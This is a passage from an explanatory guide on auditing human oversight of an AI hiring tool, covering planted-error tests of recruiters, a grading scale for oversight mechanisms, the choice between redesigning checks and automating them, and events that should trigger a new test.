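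Before accepting a low detection rate, the auditor should check the test itself. The planted errors may have had disputed answers, or the screen may have lacked the information needed to find them. It also helps to learn whether recruiters could catch the errors under better conditions. The auditor gives 30 similar cases to recruiters with no daily target that afternoon, and they catch 26 (87%). They know they are being tested and they see more errors than usual, so the figure is optimistic. Still, it makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation for the 37%.

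Interviews support the same conclusion. Recruiters say they understand the warning but fall behind their daily target when they play recordings. They also say they rarely play recordings for applicants with scores near zero, because such a score looks hopeless. Both statements are consistent with the logs, which show that recruiters play fewer recordings on busy days and fewer for applicants with very low scores.

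Other conflicts call for different answers.

Suppose recruiters caught 90% of the planted errors, but the logs showed that they confirmed most real cases within six seconds. The test cases probably stood out. Before awarding a pass, the auditor should compare the time spent on planted and real cases and repeat the test with less obvious errors.

People may say confidently that they check an AI system's outputs when the logs record little checking. In a UK government survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures don't separate careful checks from the kind the ICO saw in recruitment. Logs are better evidence of whether a recruiter opened a file, provided they cover every way of opening it, but the recruiter is the better source on why.

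If a control is hard to find but the detection rate is high, experienced staff may already know where it is. In that case, the auditor should report that the mechanism is effective for them and warn that the result may not hold for new recruits.

If a serious failure follows a good test result, it proves that oversight can fail in that way, but not that the measured rate was wrong. If the test included no errors of that kind, the result never applied to them, and the auditor should add some and test again.

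### A grading scale

A grade lets readers compare products without working through every measurement. Each route to the harm gets its own.

| Grade | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The route has no mechanism, or has a control that does nothing | Inspection, including a test case followed to its result |
| Present | The mechanism works, but nobody has shown that enough people notice it | Inspection |
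| Noticed | Enough of the intended people notice it during ordinary work | A noticing test that meets its pass mark |
| Understood | Enough of them also know what it means and what to do | A comprehension test that meets its pass mark |
| Shown effective | Overseers catch enough errors without refusing too much sound work | A planted-error test under normal workload that meets both pass marks, and logs consistent with it |

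Most mechanisms pass the tests on the scale in order, but a product can reach the top grade, effectiveness, without passing the two middle tests, which check whether people notice and understand the mechanism. For example, a required review step may have no message to notice, and experienced staff use the buried control well. Passing the two middle tests is not enough for the top grade, because people can notice and understand a mechanism that is ineffective.

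The overall grade should be the lowest grade on any route that people use to take the action. The hiring product's website earns "understood". In a smaller session with the phone app, only 8 of 20 recruiters notice the three-second pop-up, so the app stays at "present". Recruiters can send an unfair rejection from either, so the product's overall grade is "present".

The audit report should also distinguish a failed test from one that nobody ran. An outside auditor without access to the workplace may have to stop at "understood", and readers shouldn't take that as evidence that the overseers miss errors.

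### Redesign the check or replace it

When a human check fails, the employer has to decide whether to improve it or replace it with software. Automated checks can do far better than people, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands, so a person shouldn't keep the task just because a person has always done it.

The earlier diagnosis helps with this choice. If people catch the errors when they have enough time, the employer can change the conditions. If they miss them even with enough time and all the evidence, a better screen won't help much.

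The recruiters in the worked audit fall into the first group. The employer adds a button that plays the recording at the fault and lowers the daily target to allow time for listening. In a new session, 80% of those who understand the panel act correctly, up from 50%. The panel then works in about 58% of cases (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80), which is a large improvement but still below the threshold.

Software is better suited to part of this job. Gaube and colleagues' hiring example includes a tool that monitors sound quality and the rate of transcription errors. The product could leave a bad recording unscored and invite the applicant to record the answer again, instead of only warning the recruiter. This would prevent many unfair scores from reaching the recruiter. Recruiters would still make the final decision and look for problems that the software can't measure.

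The automated check needs the same planted-error test as the recruiters, using the same recordings and also measuring false alarms. The check may be unfair to applicants whose first language is not English. Transcription errors are more common for them, so the software might make them repeat the interview more often than others even when their recordings are usable. The auditor should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each language group.

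Removing the recruiter would also raise a legal question. In the UK, the ICO says employers must either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. EU rules still require a high-risk system to allow effective human oversight. A check that can hold back a rejection but never issue one avoids most of this difficulty because it leaves the decision with a person.

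### When to test again

The right interval between tests is an open question. Langer, Lazar and Baum mention system updates and changes of personnel as possible reasons for a new test, but leave the frequency undecided. Fixed dates alone would be a poor guide, since a product can change the day after an audit. The worked audit therefore ends with a list of events and the steps that each one reopens:

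- **A change to the screen or a setting:** repeat the inspection, and the noticing test if the change affects a mechanism.
- **A new model or transcription system:** look for new kinds of error and plant those.
- **A rise of more than 20% in cases per recruiter, or a new target:** repeat the planted-error test.
- **Replacement of a third of the recruiters:** repeat the noticing, understanding and planted-error tests with the new staff.
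- **A fall of a quarter in the share of flagged recordings that recruiters play:** interview recruiters, then plant errors.
- **A confirmed unfair rejection:** check whether the last test covered that kind of error.
- **A year without any of these:** repeat the inspection and a smaller planted-error test.

The thresholds are judgements, and another employer might choose different ones. Planting about five errors a month between audits would reveal a decline sooner, although a single bad month would be weak evidence with so few cases.

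The employer should also decide beforehand what happens after a failed test. The ICO suggests agreeing on a fallback, such as returning to manual review if results fall outside the accepted tolerance, and on a period for developers to fix the fault. For the hiring product, the first fallback would be to stop sending rejections from the phone app until its warning stays on screen.
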